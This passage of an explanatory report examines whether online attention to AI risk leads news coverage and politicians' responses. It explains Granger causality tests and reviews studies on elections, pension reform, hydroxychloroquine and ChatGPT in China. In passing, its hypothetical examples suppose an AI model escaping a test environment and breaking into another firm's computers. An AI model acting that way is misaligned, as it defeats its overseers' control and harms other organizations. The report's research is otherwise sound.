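Platform data have become harder to get. Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academics in 2023, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Counting posts is still cheap, however. According to X's developer page *Post Counts*, researchers can get the number of posts matching a search by minute, hour or day, back to 2006. X charges one cent per request, and a request covers 31 days, so four years of hourly counts for one search cost about 50 cents. Reading the posts costs half a cent each. Customers without a special contract can read up to 2 million posts a month, according to X's *Enterprise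 API pricing and custom plans*, and reading that many would cost $10,000.

Post counts don't measure how many people saw each post. Coxon's seven-post thread adds seven to the count, as would seven posts that nobody read. The search could include reposts, but the count would still leave out views.

Researchers' access to X's data may improve in Europe. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted a plan under which X must give eligible researchers free access to public data within six months (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, object that the plan doesn't define the "appropriate volumes of data" it promises. They had compared the posts that Instagram and TikTok showed test accounts during two elections with what the companies' research tools returned.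 Instagram's minimum follower counts alone excluded 49% of the posts. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became inaccessible within weeks. When researchers collect posts long after an event, such disappearances can make older months look quieter than they were.

Researchers used to download Facebook posts through CrowdTangle, which Meta shut down in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, keeps most data inside a closed computing environment. Bruns and Vodden (2026) report in *The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments* that Meta's environment deletes researchers' working data on the first of every month, which badly obstructs long studies. Researchers can't combine posts from different companies' environments. Meta also limits each query to 100,000 results and omits unverified personal profiles with fewer than 100 followers.

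These rules restrict tests of whether online attention leads the news less than they restrict most research, because the tests need only hourly or daily totals, which researchers can export. The rules become a problem when researchers want to change the keywords in the fifth month or find out who wrote the posts behind a spike.

### The Granger test

Researchers usually analyze the two series with vector autoregression, which uses one equation per series to relate today's value to the past values of both. The economist Clive Granger proposed the accompanying test in 1969. Online attention "Granger-causes" news coverage if adding past online attention to past coverage improves forecasts of coverage.

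Any test of whether online posts lead the news has to account for past coverage. News stories run for several days, so today's coverage of AI is often the best single predictor of tomorrow's. Posts rise during the same days, so a simple correlation would make them appear to drive coverage that was going to continue anyway.

With five days of past values, or lags, the equation for the news is:

Nₜ = a + b₁Nₜ₋₁ + … + b₅Nₜ₋₅ + c₁Oₜ₋₁ + … + c₅Oₜ₋₅ + eₜ

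Here Nₜ is news coverage on day t, Oₜ is online attention that day, a is a constant, and eₜ is the part of the day's coverage that the equation doesn't predict. The b terms measure how much coverage depends on earlier coverage, and the c terms measure how much online attention adds to the prediction. If online attention adds nothing, all five c terms are zero.

To test this, the researcher estimates the equation twice, once in full and once without the c terms. Each version leaves errors, and squaring and adding them gives the residual sum of squares, or RSS. The full version always fits at least as well, since it has more terms to work with. The F statistic measures whether it fits better by more than chance would explain:

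F = ((RSSᵣ − RSSᵤ)/p) / (RSSᵤ/(T − k))

RSSᵣ comes from the restricted equation, which leaves out online attention, and RSSᵤ comes from the full equation. Here p is the number of c terms, T is the number of usable days, and k is the number of parameters in the full equation.

In an invented example, a researcher has 125 days of data. The first five lack a complete set of lags, so 120 are usable. The full equation has 11 parameters, made up of the constant, five b terms and five c terms. The RSS is 500 without online attention and 440 with it. The top of the fraction is 60/5 = 12, the bottom is 440/109 ≈ 4.04, and F is about 2.97. If online attention were useless for forecasting, F would exceed about 2.3 only one time in twenty. The result is above that conventional 5% threshold but below the 1% threshold of about 3.2.

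The researcher could then report that past posts helped to predict coverage during those four months, reducing the sum of squared errors by 12%. The F statistic doesn't show whether more posts came before more coverage or less, so the researcher has to check the c terms for that. It also doesn't show that any journalist read a post. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) separates Granger causality, a claim about prediction, from a claim about mechanism. To infer mechanism from prediction, a researcher needs "causal sufficiency," which roughly means that the data include everything that drives both series.

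The researcher must also run the test in reverse, using past coverage to predict posts. If the invented data gave an F of 6 in that direction, the researcher could no longer describe X as the leader, because the two media might feed each other or both follow something else. This is a common outcome. *Road to the White House* (2020), on the American presidential primaries, found that Twitter and the news each predicted the other. It then ranked their influence by the size of the F statistics and p-values, which is risky because both also depend on how erratic each series is. Chen and colleagues more cautiously sorted their results by whether one side led, the other led, both did, or neither did.

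Posts and articles about AI have both multiplied since 2022, and two series can seem to predict each other just because both are growing. This shared growth has to be dealt with before testing whether one leads the other. Chen and colleagues replaced each day's value with the change from the day before, and confirmed with a further test that the new series were stable enough to use.

### How the test goes wrong

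Suppose a company announces at noon on Monday that one of its models has escaped from a test environment. X fills with posts within minutes, while reporters call the company, find an outside expert and publish that evening or on Tuesday. Monday's posts will then predict Tuesday's articles very well, even though the reporters were working from the announcement and would have written the same stories without the posts. This is probably the most serious problem for studies of AI risk news, because so much of that news begins with a company's announcement. Researchers can account for announcements, hearings and share price falls by adding them to the equation, but they can only add events that somebody has listed.

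Embargoed and other prearranged stories, such as the New York Times article on "AI 2027," also create a false lead. A researcher can correct for them only if someone has disclosed the arrangement.

Daily data can even reverse the apparent order of events, depending on which time zone is used to date them. The Wall Street Journal published its story about Coxon at about 7:46 p.m. New York time on Tuesday. The thread followed at 8:04, and most other coverage appeared on Wednesday. By New York dates, the thread came a day before most of the articles, so X seems to lead. But X reports its counts in Universal Time, in which Wednesday began at 8:00 p.m. in New York. By those dates, the Journal's story falls on Tuesday and the thread on Wednesday, so the news seems to lead.

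Coarse data can also produce a lead where none exists. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) simulated one series that drove another, then thinned or averaged the data, much as a researcher does when converting hourly data to daily. Two alternatives held up better than the standard test. The first subtracts the strength of influence in one direction from the strength in the other. The second also runs the data backward in time, because a real lead should then reverse direction.

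A search of X also picks up the news media's own posts. The New York Times promotes its articles there, as do its reporters and many of its readers, so the newspaper's own work can be counted as online attention. Researchers can exclude accounts by name, but X limits each search to 1,024 characters, which leaves room for perhaps sixty accounts. They could instead count the news accounts' posts separately, in batches, and subtract them, but the total would still include posts from readers who are only passing on an article.

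Running many tests also produces some positive results by chance. Three keywords, three platforms, two directions and five choices of lag length make 90 tests, of which four or five would pass the 5% significance threshold even if no medium influenced any other. *What We Read, What We Search* (2018) tested 37,056 pairs of countries for links between media attention and public attention. At a 5% threshold, about 1,850 pairs would pass by chance in each direction. The study reported 2,594 pairs in which media attention led and 5,817 in which public attention led, so chance could explain many of these results, especially in the smaller group.

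A simple remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. In the invented example, three keywords in two directions make six tests, which raises the required F from 2.3 to about 3.3, so the result of 2.97 no longer passes. *Triggered* (2026), on news and online communities, corrected for multiple tests and also checked whether the forecasting errors still contained a pattern. Such a pattern suggests that the equation doesn't fully account for the effect of a series' own past values, which may then be wrongly attributed to the other series. Chen and colleagues kept only findings that reappeared in at least 95% of repeated runs on resampled data, and still advised readers to treat them as suggestive rather than causal.

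For AI risk, it would also be wise to repeat the test without September 2026. Squaring the errors gives extreme days much more weight, so a single media storm could account for most of the improvement from 500 to 440. The result would then be evidence about one episode rather than a general pattern.

### Designs that come closer to cause

Hourly data remove most of the midnight problem but introduce a daily rhythm. If people post in the evening and newsrooms publish in the morning, evening posts will predict morning articles every day, so the equation has to control for the hour of day. Hourly data also do little to rule out outside events as the cause, because people on X can respond to them within minutes.

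Links and quotations give more direct evidence of how a story traveled. The phrase "gambling with our lives" is distinctive enough that a researcher could sort every article containing it by publication time and see which ones linked to Coxon's thread and which credited the Journal. *Media Cloud* (Roberts, Bhargava and colleagues, 2021) describes an older version of the Media Cloud system that had a tool for following links between stories. The team retired that version in 2023, and the new one doesn't release the text of articles, so researchers must now collect it themselves. Tracking links and quotations misses reporters who got the idea from a post but never mentioned the post.

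Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer (2022), in *Social Media Influence Mainstream Media*, combined tracing with a way of separating popularity from newsworthiness. They grouped nearly two billion tweets and the articles of about 200 news outlets by event, so that they could compare individual stories instead of daily totals. An important event will attract both popular tweets and news coverage, so finding the two together doesn't show that the tweets caused the coverage. They therefore looked for differences in popularity that had little to do with the event's importance. An earlier version, Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer (2020), built this measure from how central the users tweeting about an event were in Twitter's network and how much other news was competing for attention at the time.

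Neither a user's connections nor the timing of a tweet would be convincing alone, because well-connected users may pick better stories and a busy news day directly reduces the space in a newspaper. The combination is easier to defend, because an editor has little reason to care whether a well-connected user happened to tweet at a quiet moment, except that it made the story more popular. For AI risk, the equivalent would be to compare two similar warnings, one of which a widely followed account happened to share on a quiet afternoon.

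Internet outages also cause accidental variation in online posting. Hatte, Madinier and Zhuravskaya, in *Reading Twitter in the Newsroom*, compared American television coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict when people in the area had internet access and when local outages had cut them off. If the fighting didn't cause the outages, a difference in coverage points to the missing posts as the cause. The design suits AI risk less well because the posts don't come from a single region, so a local outage wouldn't stop most of them. An outage of X lasting a few hours would only delay a thread announcing a resignation. The outage would also be news, and would occupy the technology reporters who might otherwise cover the thread.

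Randomizing publication dates is the best way to separate the effect of online content from that of outside events. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White studied the opposite direction, randomizing when news outlets ran stories and measuring the response on social media. A campaign group with twenty finished videos about AI could test the effect of online content by grouping forty weeks into pairs and tossing a coin to decide which week in each pair got a video. Model releases and hearings would then fall about equally often in weeks with and without a video, so any consistent difference in coverage would be due to the videos. Twenty ordinary videos would probably not change newspaper coverage, but that result would be weak evidence about the effect of the rare post with 100 million views, which nobody can produce on demand.

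### A convincing test for AI risk

A good test would start with a fixed list of perhaps twenty newsrooms, including the AP, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the main broadcasters. It would record the minute each story first appeared and count each agency story only once. Human readers would review several hundred articles to check how well the searches worked. The test would track stories about extinction separately from stories about jobs, bias and other harms, since a post might increase coverage of one at the expense of another.

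The test would need hourly posts from X, in the same time zone as the news data and excluding news organizations' accounts, with view counts for the most popular posts. The data should cover at least January 2023 to the end of 2026, to include both 2023 letters, the essays of February 2026, Coxon's thread and the long stretches between them. The researchers would publish their keywords, lags and list of outside events before looking at the results. They would test whether online attention leads the news and whether the news leads online attention, and correct for coordinated launches.

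All of that would still only show who tends to move first. The most informative comparison is between online warnings that looked alike before anyone had seen them, with similar authors and messages and in similar weeks, but where some spread widely and others got little attention. Articles about a successful warning itself should not count, because a widely shared warning is bound to get some coverage. The comparison should test whether the same newsrooms then ran more stories about other aspects of AI risk than they did after the failures, and whether those stories linked to the warning or repeated something found only there.

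If news coverage rose just as much after online warnings that drew little attention, the events of those weeks would explain the rise better than online attention would, however large the F statistic. These ignored warnings will be the hardest data to collect, because no newspaper recorded them and some people have deleted theirs, so a search of X in 2027 will miss them.

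## What the tests have found, for other subjects and for AI

The best experiment on influence between the news and social media measures the effect of the news on social media. Shumer's essay spread in the opposite direction, from social media to the news. Most studies of influence in that direction compare daily or monthly counts, and their results vary with the subject, platform and period.

### A randomized test of news coverage

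King, Schneer and White ran an experiment with 48 mostly small American media outlets between 2014 and 2016, which they reported in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017). Groups of these outlets wrote and published articles on subjects the researchers had approved. The researchers picked the publication dates at random so that outside events would not distort the comparison.

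Over the week, the articles added 13,166 posts to Twitter discussion of the broad policy area, or about 62.7% of a normal day's volume. That implies about 21,000 posts on a normal day and 147,000 in a normal week, so discussion over the whole week rose by roughly 9%, which is still a lot for a handful of small outlets.

The experiment makes it more plausible that the early newspaper stories about "AI 2027" and Coxon's resignation added to the online discussion, but it doesn't suggest that those stories caused most of it. Coxon's first post alone got about twelve times as many reposts as there were extra posts in the experiment, although The Wall Street Journal has far more readers than the outlets King and his colleagues recruited.

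The nearest equivalent for the opposite direction is Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer's comparison of French news events, which found that a story's popularity on Twitter increased its mainstream coverage. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment but stronger than a comparison of daily totals.

### Elections

Much of the remaining evidence comes from election campaigns, because they produce plenty of news and have fixed dates. Groshek and Groshek (2013), in *Agenda Trending*, followed four agendas for 45 days around the American midterm elections of November 2010. Once a day they recorded the top stories on the websites of the New York Times and CNN, the ten leading topics on Twitter and the eight news stories that Facebook users had shared most. They sorted the 1,710 items into 17 categories and ran Granger tests on the two largest, politics and culture.

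In politics, the New York Times led Twitter (p = 0.02). In culture, CNN led Facebook, and Twitter led CNN. No other test between a news outlet and a social network reached the 5% threshold, though the test of whether Twitter led CNN on politics came fairly close (p = 0.11). The news led in two of eight tests, and social media led in one of eight. Groshek and Groshek conclude that traditional media still mostly set the agenda. That may be true, but two results against one is weak evidence for it, and with 16 tests, about one would reach the threshold by chance.

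The Facebook list also favored the news because it consisted of news stories, which somebody had to publish before anyone could share them. Politics hardly appeared among Twitter's leading topics until Election Day, so the result for politics depends heavily on a few days in November.

Conway, Tsetsi and colleagues (2022) note that two earlier studies, of the 2012 and 2016 presidential primaries, also concluded that newspapers set the agenda for candidates' own Twitter feeds. Candidates have staff who read the papers every morning and write replies, so their feeds may follow the news more closely than other users' do.

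Chen and colleagues compared how credible and less credible news sites covered the 2016 and 2020 elections, which is relevant to whether obscure websites can lead established newsrooms. The study did not include social media. For each candidate, they tested the ten most common topics over 90-day periods. Credible sites persistently led on an average of 5.5 topics in coverage of the Republican candidate and three in coverage of the Democrat, while less credible sites did not persistently lead on any.

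The credible sites' lead shrank in coverage of the Democratic candidates. They led on four topics about Hillary Clinton in 2016 but two about Joe Biden in 2020, while the number of topics on which the two kinds of site influenced each other rose from one to four. The sites also increasingly described the same subjects in different words. Between the two elections, the correlation between opposing groups of sites fell by an average of 0.04 for topics and 0.35 for keywords.

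Vargo and Guo (2017), in *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting*, found instead that partisan sites played a leading role in the whole agenda of American online media in 2015. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a partisan site can be credible. When Chen and her colleagues divided their sites by ideology instead, right-leaning ones did lead on a few topics about Donald Trump in 2020. Vargo and Guo also measured the links between issues across a year of news, whereas Chen and her colleagues measured how much attention headlines about the candidates gave each topic. For someone who wants to get a warning about AI into the newspapers, a partisan site with a loyal readership might be a better place to start than a disreputable one.

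### Pension reform in the Netherlands

AI risk has no election day, which makes it more like a long policy dispute than a campaign. Van den Heijkant, van Selm and colleagues (2019), in *Intermedia Agenda Setting in a Policy Reform Debate*, studied the debate over raising the Dutch retirement age from 2009 to 2016, using 5,002 articles from five national newspapers and 77,908 messages from Twitter, Facebook, blogs and forums. They used words that tended to occur together to identify subissues, such as purchasing power, financial risks and relations between employers and unions, and tested seven of these month by month.

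With all seven combined, each medium predicted the other. One extra newspaper article a month on a subissue, averaged over the previous three months, was associated with 0.449 more social media messages, and one extra message was associated with 0.023 more articles. These two figures can't be compared directly because an article and a message are very different units. Judging from the totals, an average month had about 37 articles and 185 messages on each subissue. Ten percent more articles would therefore mean about 0.9% more messages, and ten percent more messages would mean about 1.2% more articles. Both effects were small, and they were about equal in proportion.

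Newspapers had more influence when van den Heijkant and her colleagues tested each subissue separately. Newspapers led social media on financial risks and purchasing power. Social media led newspapers only on the practical arrangements of the pension system, and the cumulative effect over five months was close to zero. The researchers found no influence in either direction on the other four subissues.

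For the two subissues on which newspapers led, the model attributed 72% and 77% of the later variation on social media to the newspapers. Such large shares deserve some suspicion. Newspapers and social media tended to depart from the model's predictions in the same direction in the same month (a correlation of 0.86), and monthly data can't show which moved first. The analysis still has to credit those shared movements to one or the other. van den Heijkant and colleagues acknowledge that outside events, or influence that takes less than a month, could explain the correlation. There were too few articles to repeat the tests with weekly data.

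They also left the newspapers' own posts in the social media data, which could make newspapers look more influential than they were.

### When both follow the same event

Dramatic events kept interrupting the 2020 controversy over hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that politicians and some doctors promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. Larger trials later found no meaningful benefit for hospitalized patients. Researchers counted mentions of the drug from March to October 2020 in 2,276 items from American television and newspapers, 416,087 tweets and 28,566 Facebook posts. They then tested whether one day's attention in each medium predicted the next day's attention in the others.

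One study found no consistent influence between the news and social media in either direction. Cable news did not lead Twitter or Facebook. Twitter had little influence on the news, and Facebook had only small effects on broadcast news and newspapers (coefficients of 0.17 and 0.15). But attention to hydroxychloroquine often surged everywhere at once, which can happen when reporters and social media users respond independently to the same events. The largest shared surge came in May 2020, when President Trump said on the 18th that he was taking the drug and The Lancet published a study on the 22nd, later retracted, that linked it to higher mortality.

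Influence among news media was much stronger. Cable news predicted the next day's broadcast news (0.98) and newspaper coverage (0.46). However, the whole statistical model was unstable. Taken literally, it implied that a disturbance could grow to 2.6 times its size each day instead of dying away. No news story grows like that for long, so the researchers relied only on the model's next-day estimates. The instability is a reason to be careful with both the strong result for cable news and the weak results for social media.

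According to the Media Manipulation Casebook's *Trading Up the Chain*, the rumor that the drug worked began as a Google document made to look like science, and passed quickly from there to President Trump and his administration. Even a flawless model of daily totals would have missed this, because one document adds almost nothing to a day's count of posts. So an online text can start a story even when the amount of online discussion has no measurable effect on the amount of news. The same could happen with AI risk. A senator might read one essay, talk about it on television and set off thousands of posts and articles, and a Granger test on the totals would show only that both rose at the same time.

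Another study of pandemic science followed individual papers, which makes it easier to see whether a story started online. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (Efstratiou, Russo and Luceri, 2026) compared 1.24 million tweets with 211,000 news articles about scientific papers. News outlets tended to report a paper after "superspreaders," the accounts whose posts spread most widely, had drawn attention to it.

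That is better evidence of which came first than matching totals would be, because it compares coverage of the same paper in both places. But Efstratiou and colleagues also found that experts who supported the scientific consensus mostly shared papers that mainstream and medical outlets covered, while contrarian experts shared papers that low-quality or conspiratorial sites promoted. Experts and reporters with similar interests might choose the same papers independently, and the experts might be first only because a tweet takes less time to write than an article.

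### When social media lead and when they follow

These conflicting results make more sense given who had the information first and whether journalists had a reason to look for it online.

Social media have an advantage when ordinary people see something before reporters do. In one comparison that Groshek and Groshek cite, CNN was ahead of Twitter more than half the time, but Twitter was first with some live events such as accidents and sports matches. Social media can also lead on subjects that newsrooms have neglected. Groshek and Groshek describe research in which YouTube videos about Proposition 8, California's ballot measure on same-sex marriage, drew attention ahead of professional news coverage in 2009. Van den Heijkant and colleagues mention that blogs increased newspapers' attention to "Climategate," the dispute over climate scientists' leaked emails.

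News organizations have the advantage when the information comes from ministries, courts or experts whom reporters call every week. Few people know how interest rates affect a pension fund until someone explains it. Van den Heijkant and her colleagues suspect that this is why newspapers led on financial risks, and they relate it to the older finding that the media matter most for issues people don't experience themselves. Purchasing power fits this explanation less well, because newspapers also led on that subissue, even though people notice it in every shop.

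Who leads whom can also change within a few months. Yoo (2024), in *A Multivariate Time-Series Analysis of the Agenda-Setting Effects Among News Media*, studied attention to immigration around the 2016 presidential election, using 4,981 stories from nine American news organizations and a network of 227,962 tweets. Yoo separated "Twitter elites," who had verified accounts or were among the most retweeted 10%, from ordinary users. In the 39 days up to the election, neither group led the news or followed it. In the following 84 days, both groups led the news, and the news also led ordinary users but not the elites.

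The effects after the election were substantial. Yoo measured them with partial eta squared, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a predictor accounts for. It was 0.18 for the elites' influence on the news, 0.20 for ordinary users' influence on the news and 0.17 for the news's influence on ordinary users. Before the election, the elites' influence on the news had measured 0.05 and ordinary users' influence 0.04.

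Yoo's explanation is that Trump's victory made immigration urgent, so journalists watched Twitter for reactions while users watched the news for policy. That is plausible, but the two periods are hard to compare. The later period had more than twice as many days, which made effects easier to detect. The test of the elites' influence in that period also used five days of past values instead of two, and adding past values raises the measured effect a little even when they add only noise. Yoo also excluded tweets by Trump and government officials. Trump issued executive orders on immigration within a week of taking office in January 2017, and these could have prompted both the tweets and the stories.

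The split between elites and other users may matter a great deal for AI, because a researcher at an AI company knows things that reporters don't, while someone who has only read about superintelligence has nothing comparable to offer a newsroom. Insiders' posts therefore probably lead the news more often than the general volume of posts does, and a test that combines insiders' posts with everyone else's could miss the insiders' influence.

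One medium may lead another in how much attention a subject gets but follow it in how the subject is presented. In research on a ferry disaster that van den Heijkant and her colleagues describe, Twitter influenced how much attention the news gave the event, while the news influenced whom Twitter users blamed. If the same happened with AI, a post on X might bring a subject to reporters' attention, and their articles might then influence whether people on X blamed one company, the whole industry or the government. Tweets and newspapers also presented hydroxychloroquine differently. Half of the tweets treated the drug mainly as a conflict and only 6% as a risk to public health, while 32% of newspaper items stressed the risk.

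### ChatGPT in China

Chen, Chen and Lu (2025), in *Buzz Across Borders*, tested these ideas on AI, though on a product rather than on its dangers. Their subject was coverage of ChatGPT in China, where OpenAI's chatbot attracted intense interest even though most people had little access to it. They collected items that mentioned it in the year from its release on November 30, 2022:

- 30,061 posts by news organizations on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, which served as the measure of Chinese news;
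- 226,374 Weibo posts by other accounts;
- 71,457 English-language articles from news sources around the world, collected through Media Cloud;
- 807,508 Facebook posts, which stood in for discussion outside China.

They counted each set by day and, having tried lags of one to ten days, settled on five, which gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity. The equation for Chinese news has this form, with i running from 1 to 5:

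ΔCₜ = a + Σ (bᵢΔCₜ₋ᵢ + gᵢΔGₜ₋ᵢ + fᵢΔFₜ₋ᵢ + wᵢΔWₜ₋ᵢ) + eₜ

Δ is the change since the previous day, C is Chinese news, G is global news, F is Facebook and W is Weibo. The three Granger tests concern the g, f and w terms.

| Series used to predict Chinese news | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Global news | 2.24 | 0.050 |
| Facebook | 2.92 | 0.013 |
| Weibo posts by other accounts | 13.73 | below 0.001 |

Chen, Chen and Lu accept all three results as evidence of influence on Chinese news. The result for global news is borderline. A second version of the test gave p = 0.048, so whether the result passes depends on which version is used, and it fails if the threshold is lowered to about 0.017 to account for running three tests. At that threshold, the Facebook result still passes narrowly and the Weibo result passes easily.

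The table lists ten degrees of freedom for the Weibo test, but a test using five lags of one series should have five, as the other two tests do. Testing two series together or a misprint could explain the difference. The statistic is so large that a correction probably wouldn't reverse the finding, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much more Weibo mattered than Facebook.

A bigger problem is that Chen, Chen and Lu measured both Chinese news and Chinese public discussion on Weibo. They had good reasons to use Weibo, since many people in China get their news there and other archives hold fewer items. But a change in what Weibo promotes could raise both measures within hours. News organizations also post on Weibo partly to join whatever is popular, so their posts may follow its trends more closely than their front pages do. The result shows that Weibo users' posts helped predict what newsrooms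 posted on Weibo, but it does not show that they changed what newsrooms decided to investigate.

The newsrooms were also atypical. During the steepest rise in coverage, from January 27 to February 9, 2023, the financial news service Cailian Press posted most often, followed by Sina Tech. No Communist Party media or central traditional outlets were among the top ten. Commercial sites that depend on clicks have more reason to cover a popular subject than a state newspaper does.

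The published table covers only influence on Chinese news, not whether Chinese news led Weibo users, so it can't show whether the users led the news more than they followed it. Other findings in the article suggest that they often followed, since news organizations were frequently the first to use the hashtags that spread during those two weeks. Weibo hashtags are long and read like headlines, such as one announcing that Microsoft had built ChatGPT into its search engine Bing.

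That hashtag also illustrates a problem with the model, which had no terms for outside events. On February 7, Sina Tech reported that the Chinese search company Baidu would test a rival chatbot, and users reposted the item 6,602 times. Baidu's announcement alone could have prompted both posts and news that week.

The five-day window also misses what may be the most interesting sequence in the data. Global news and Facebook users took up ChatGPT soon after its release, but Chinese media and Weibo users paid it little attention until late January, almost two months later. Interest may have spread to China from abroad, or the subject may have become important to Chinese newsrooms only when Chinese companies began to compete. A test of daily changes can't distinguish between these explanations.

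### Faster growth is not influence

Another group of researchers compared how quickly discussion of ChatGPT grew in different places. They gathered about 3 million posts and articles that mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI between November 25, 2022 and February 25, 2023. The posts came from Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and YouTube, and the articles from GDELT. To each source they fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped line that biologists use for a population that grows quickly and then levels off:

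share of the final total reached by day t = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(t − β)))

α sets how steep the curve is, and β is the day it reaches half its final height. The area under each curve gives a speed index between 0 and 1, which is higher when content builds up sooner. Content about ChatGPT built up faster on Twitter, YouTube and Reddit than on Facebook and Instagram, and more slowly in the news than on social media. The same pattern held for COVID-19 vaccines, a topic that spread faster than ChatGPT on every platform. The researchers took the gap between social media and the news as a sign that social media users were leading the way in producing content about ChatGPT.

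However, the curves measure different things. The social media curve counts each person once, on the day of their first post, while the news curve counts every article. Suppose 1,000 people and 100 newspapers all start writing about ChatGPT on the same day, and each produces one item a day for 90 days. The curve for people reaches its maximum on the first day, because nobody new joins after that. The curve for articles reaches half its maximum only on day 45. Social media would look much faster, even though both started on the same day.

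A curve for newspapers' first articles would be a fairer comparison, but it still wouldn't show influence, since posts appear sooner than articles even when both follow the same announcement. Each curve is also scaled to its own total, so it doesn't show whether a newspaper would have published less if people had posted less. GDELT supplied an article only if its web address contained a search term, which would exclude a story about ChatGPT whose address mentioned only "chatbots."

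Twitter users devoted a larger share of their discussion to the dangers of language models than users elsewhere did. But the category for these dangers covered privacy, bias, misinformation and ways of getting around a chatbot's safeguards, and the researchers did not measure how fast discussion of those dangers grew or whether it came before news about them.

### How far the results carry over to AI risk

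None of these studies tests whether online attention to AI risk leads news coverage of it. The Chinese study comes closest in subject, but it counted every item that mentioned ChatGPT. When Chen, Chen and Lu sorted the news by topic, ethical and legal concerns made up 12.9% of the Chinese items and 14.9% of the global ones, and regulation made up another 10.0% and 11.4%. Most of the coverage was about companies, money and education, so the daily totals could rise and fall for weeks without any change in attention to risk.

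A popular new product also gives journalists more material than a distant risk does. In early 2023, millions of people could try ChatGPT and post its answers, and each strange or impressive answer was a possible story. A risk such as human extinction provides no similar examples to post. Posts about present harms, such as a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice, are more like the ChatGPT posts, so the Chinese result is a better guide to them than to warnings about superintelligence.

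The randomized experiment probably carries over to AI best, because it covered broad policy areas and did not depend on anything peculiar to one of them. News stories get people talking, and there is little reason to think AI would be an exception. The size of the effect could differ, because Twitter has since become X, with different owners and a different feed. AI also attracts so many posts that the effect of a few articles in small outlets might be hard to detect.

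In the other direction, the French study gives a reason to expect that a warning's popularity online can add to its news coverage, though how much it adds for AI risk is unknown. Daily counts of posts and articles about AI risk might look like those in the hydroxychloroquine research, since both subjects involve disputed science, prominent people and sudden announcements. When a company reveals that its model has broken into another firm's computers, posts and articles will probably surge together. A Granger test on daily counts would then find little influence in either direction, even if reporters had taken their best quotation from one researcher's thread.

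Such a null result would be evidence against the volume of online discussion driving newspapers' interest in AI risk, but much weaker evidence against the influence of particular posts, such as the Shumer essay that Fortune reprinted.

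## Whether lawmakers respond to online attention and news coverage

The dozens of statements that members of Congress made in the two days after Jacob Coxon's post are weak evidence that Congress will regulate AI. Commenting on a warning is easy, but acting on it takes committee time, money and the goodwill of colleagues, all of which are scarce. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had got through committees that summer, but that none had reached the House floor as of nine days after the post.

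### Cheap and costly responses

A post on X, an interview or a question at a press conference takes a few minutes and doesn't commit a lawmaker to anything. A hearing is a bigger commitment, because a committee can hold only so many and its staff must prepare for each one. Votes and budgets are the biggest, because they take time or money away from other subjects and an opponent can bring up a vote in the next campaign.

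Bills are harder to classify, because any member of Congress can introduce one and most never leave the committee that receives them. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, citing a Brennan Center for Justice tracker, reports more than 150 AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. A short bill with no chance of passing is closer to a press release than to a decision, but one that runs to hundreds of pages takes months of work even if it fails.

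Researchers who disagree about the media's power over politics have often measured different kinds of response. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, compared 19 earlier studies. Almost half found a strong influence, and four found hardly any. The studies that found a strong influence all measured what Walgrave and Van Aelst call the symbolic agenda, such as the subjects a president mentions in speeches and press statements. This agenda also includes debates and hearings, since neither changes a rule. Studies of the substantial agenda, meaning laws and spending, found much less influence. More than thirty further studies appeared in the ten years from 2005, according to *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda*.

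### When politicians follow the media

Walgrave and Van Aelst argue that politicians take up subjects in the news mainly because they treat coverage as a sign of what voters want, whether or not it influences voters. Politicians also read a lot of news, which can alarm them as it does anyone else, and they use the media to send messages to one another. They could treat view counts as a sign of what voters want too. Anyone in a senator's office could see Coxon's view count pass 100 million, although AI ranked only 29th among voters' concerns that month.

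The media influence politicians more when an issue is new, so that they have not yet taken a position, and when people cannot observe the issue for themselves. Negative coverage has more influence than positive coverage, as does coverage that points to a clear solution rather than hedging heavily. Influence also grows when many outlets cover a problem in the same way for a long time, and when one office is clearly responsible for the problem.

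AI risk meets only some of these conditions. It was new to most politicians in 2026 and invisible to most voters, and September's coverage was grim. But Coxon's proposed remedy, a temporary ban on improving models, got much less attention than his fear. Responsibility for AI is also spread across many committees and agencies, so a senator who does nothing can say that someone else is responsible.

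Walgrave and Van Aelst also expect the response to depend on who is responding. Members of the opposition can speak at once, because they have no policy to defend and no coalition to consult. Governments tend to respond more slowly but do more. A powerful, directly elected president is most likely to act quickly and substantially. A slow symbolic response is the least likely, since a gesture is of little use once coverage has shifted to other topics.

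They also found that the media have little influence on parties in the last weeks of an election campaign, when the parties supply so much of the news. Coxon posted eight weeks before the midterm elections of November 3. The theory would therefore predict many quick statements in September and legislation months later, if at all. That is roughly what happened, but a hack or a newspaper investigation would probably have led to the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that the post was the cause.

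### Legislators and the public on Twitter

Members of Congress seem to follow what people discuss online, at least in what they say. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) compared about 651,000 tweets that members sent in 2013 and 2014 with tweets from four groups: about 25,000 randomly chosen American users, 10,000 who followed at least one of five large news organizations, and 10,000 supporters of each party. The study counted users as a party's supporters if they followed at least three of its members of Congress and none of the other party's. It measured news coverage using tweets from the 36 largest media outlets.

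Barberá and colleagues used topic-modeling software to sort the tweets into 100 topics, from which they drew 46 political issues, such as gun violence, Ebola and student debt. They used vector autoregression with seven days of past values to estimate what happens after a group raises its attention to an issue from zero to 10% of its tweets for one day. The table gives the extra attention from members of Congress, in percentage points added up over the next 15 days.

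| Group whose attention rises | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the member's own party | About 3 | About 3 |
| Supporters of the other party | 2.5 | 2 |
| Followers of news organizations | 2.25 | 1.75 |
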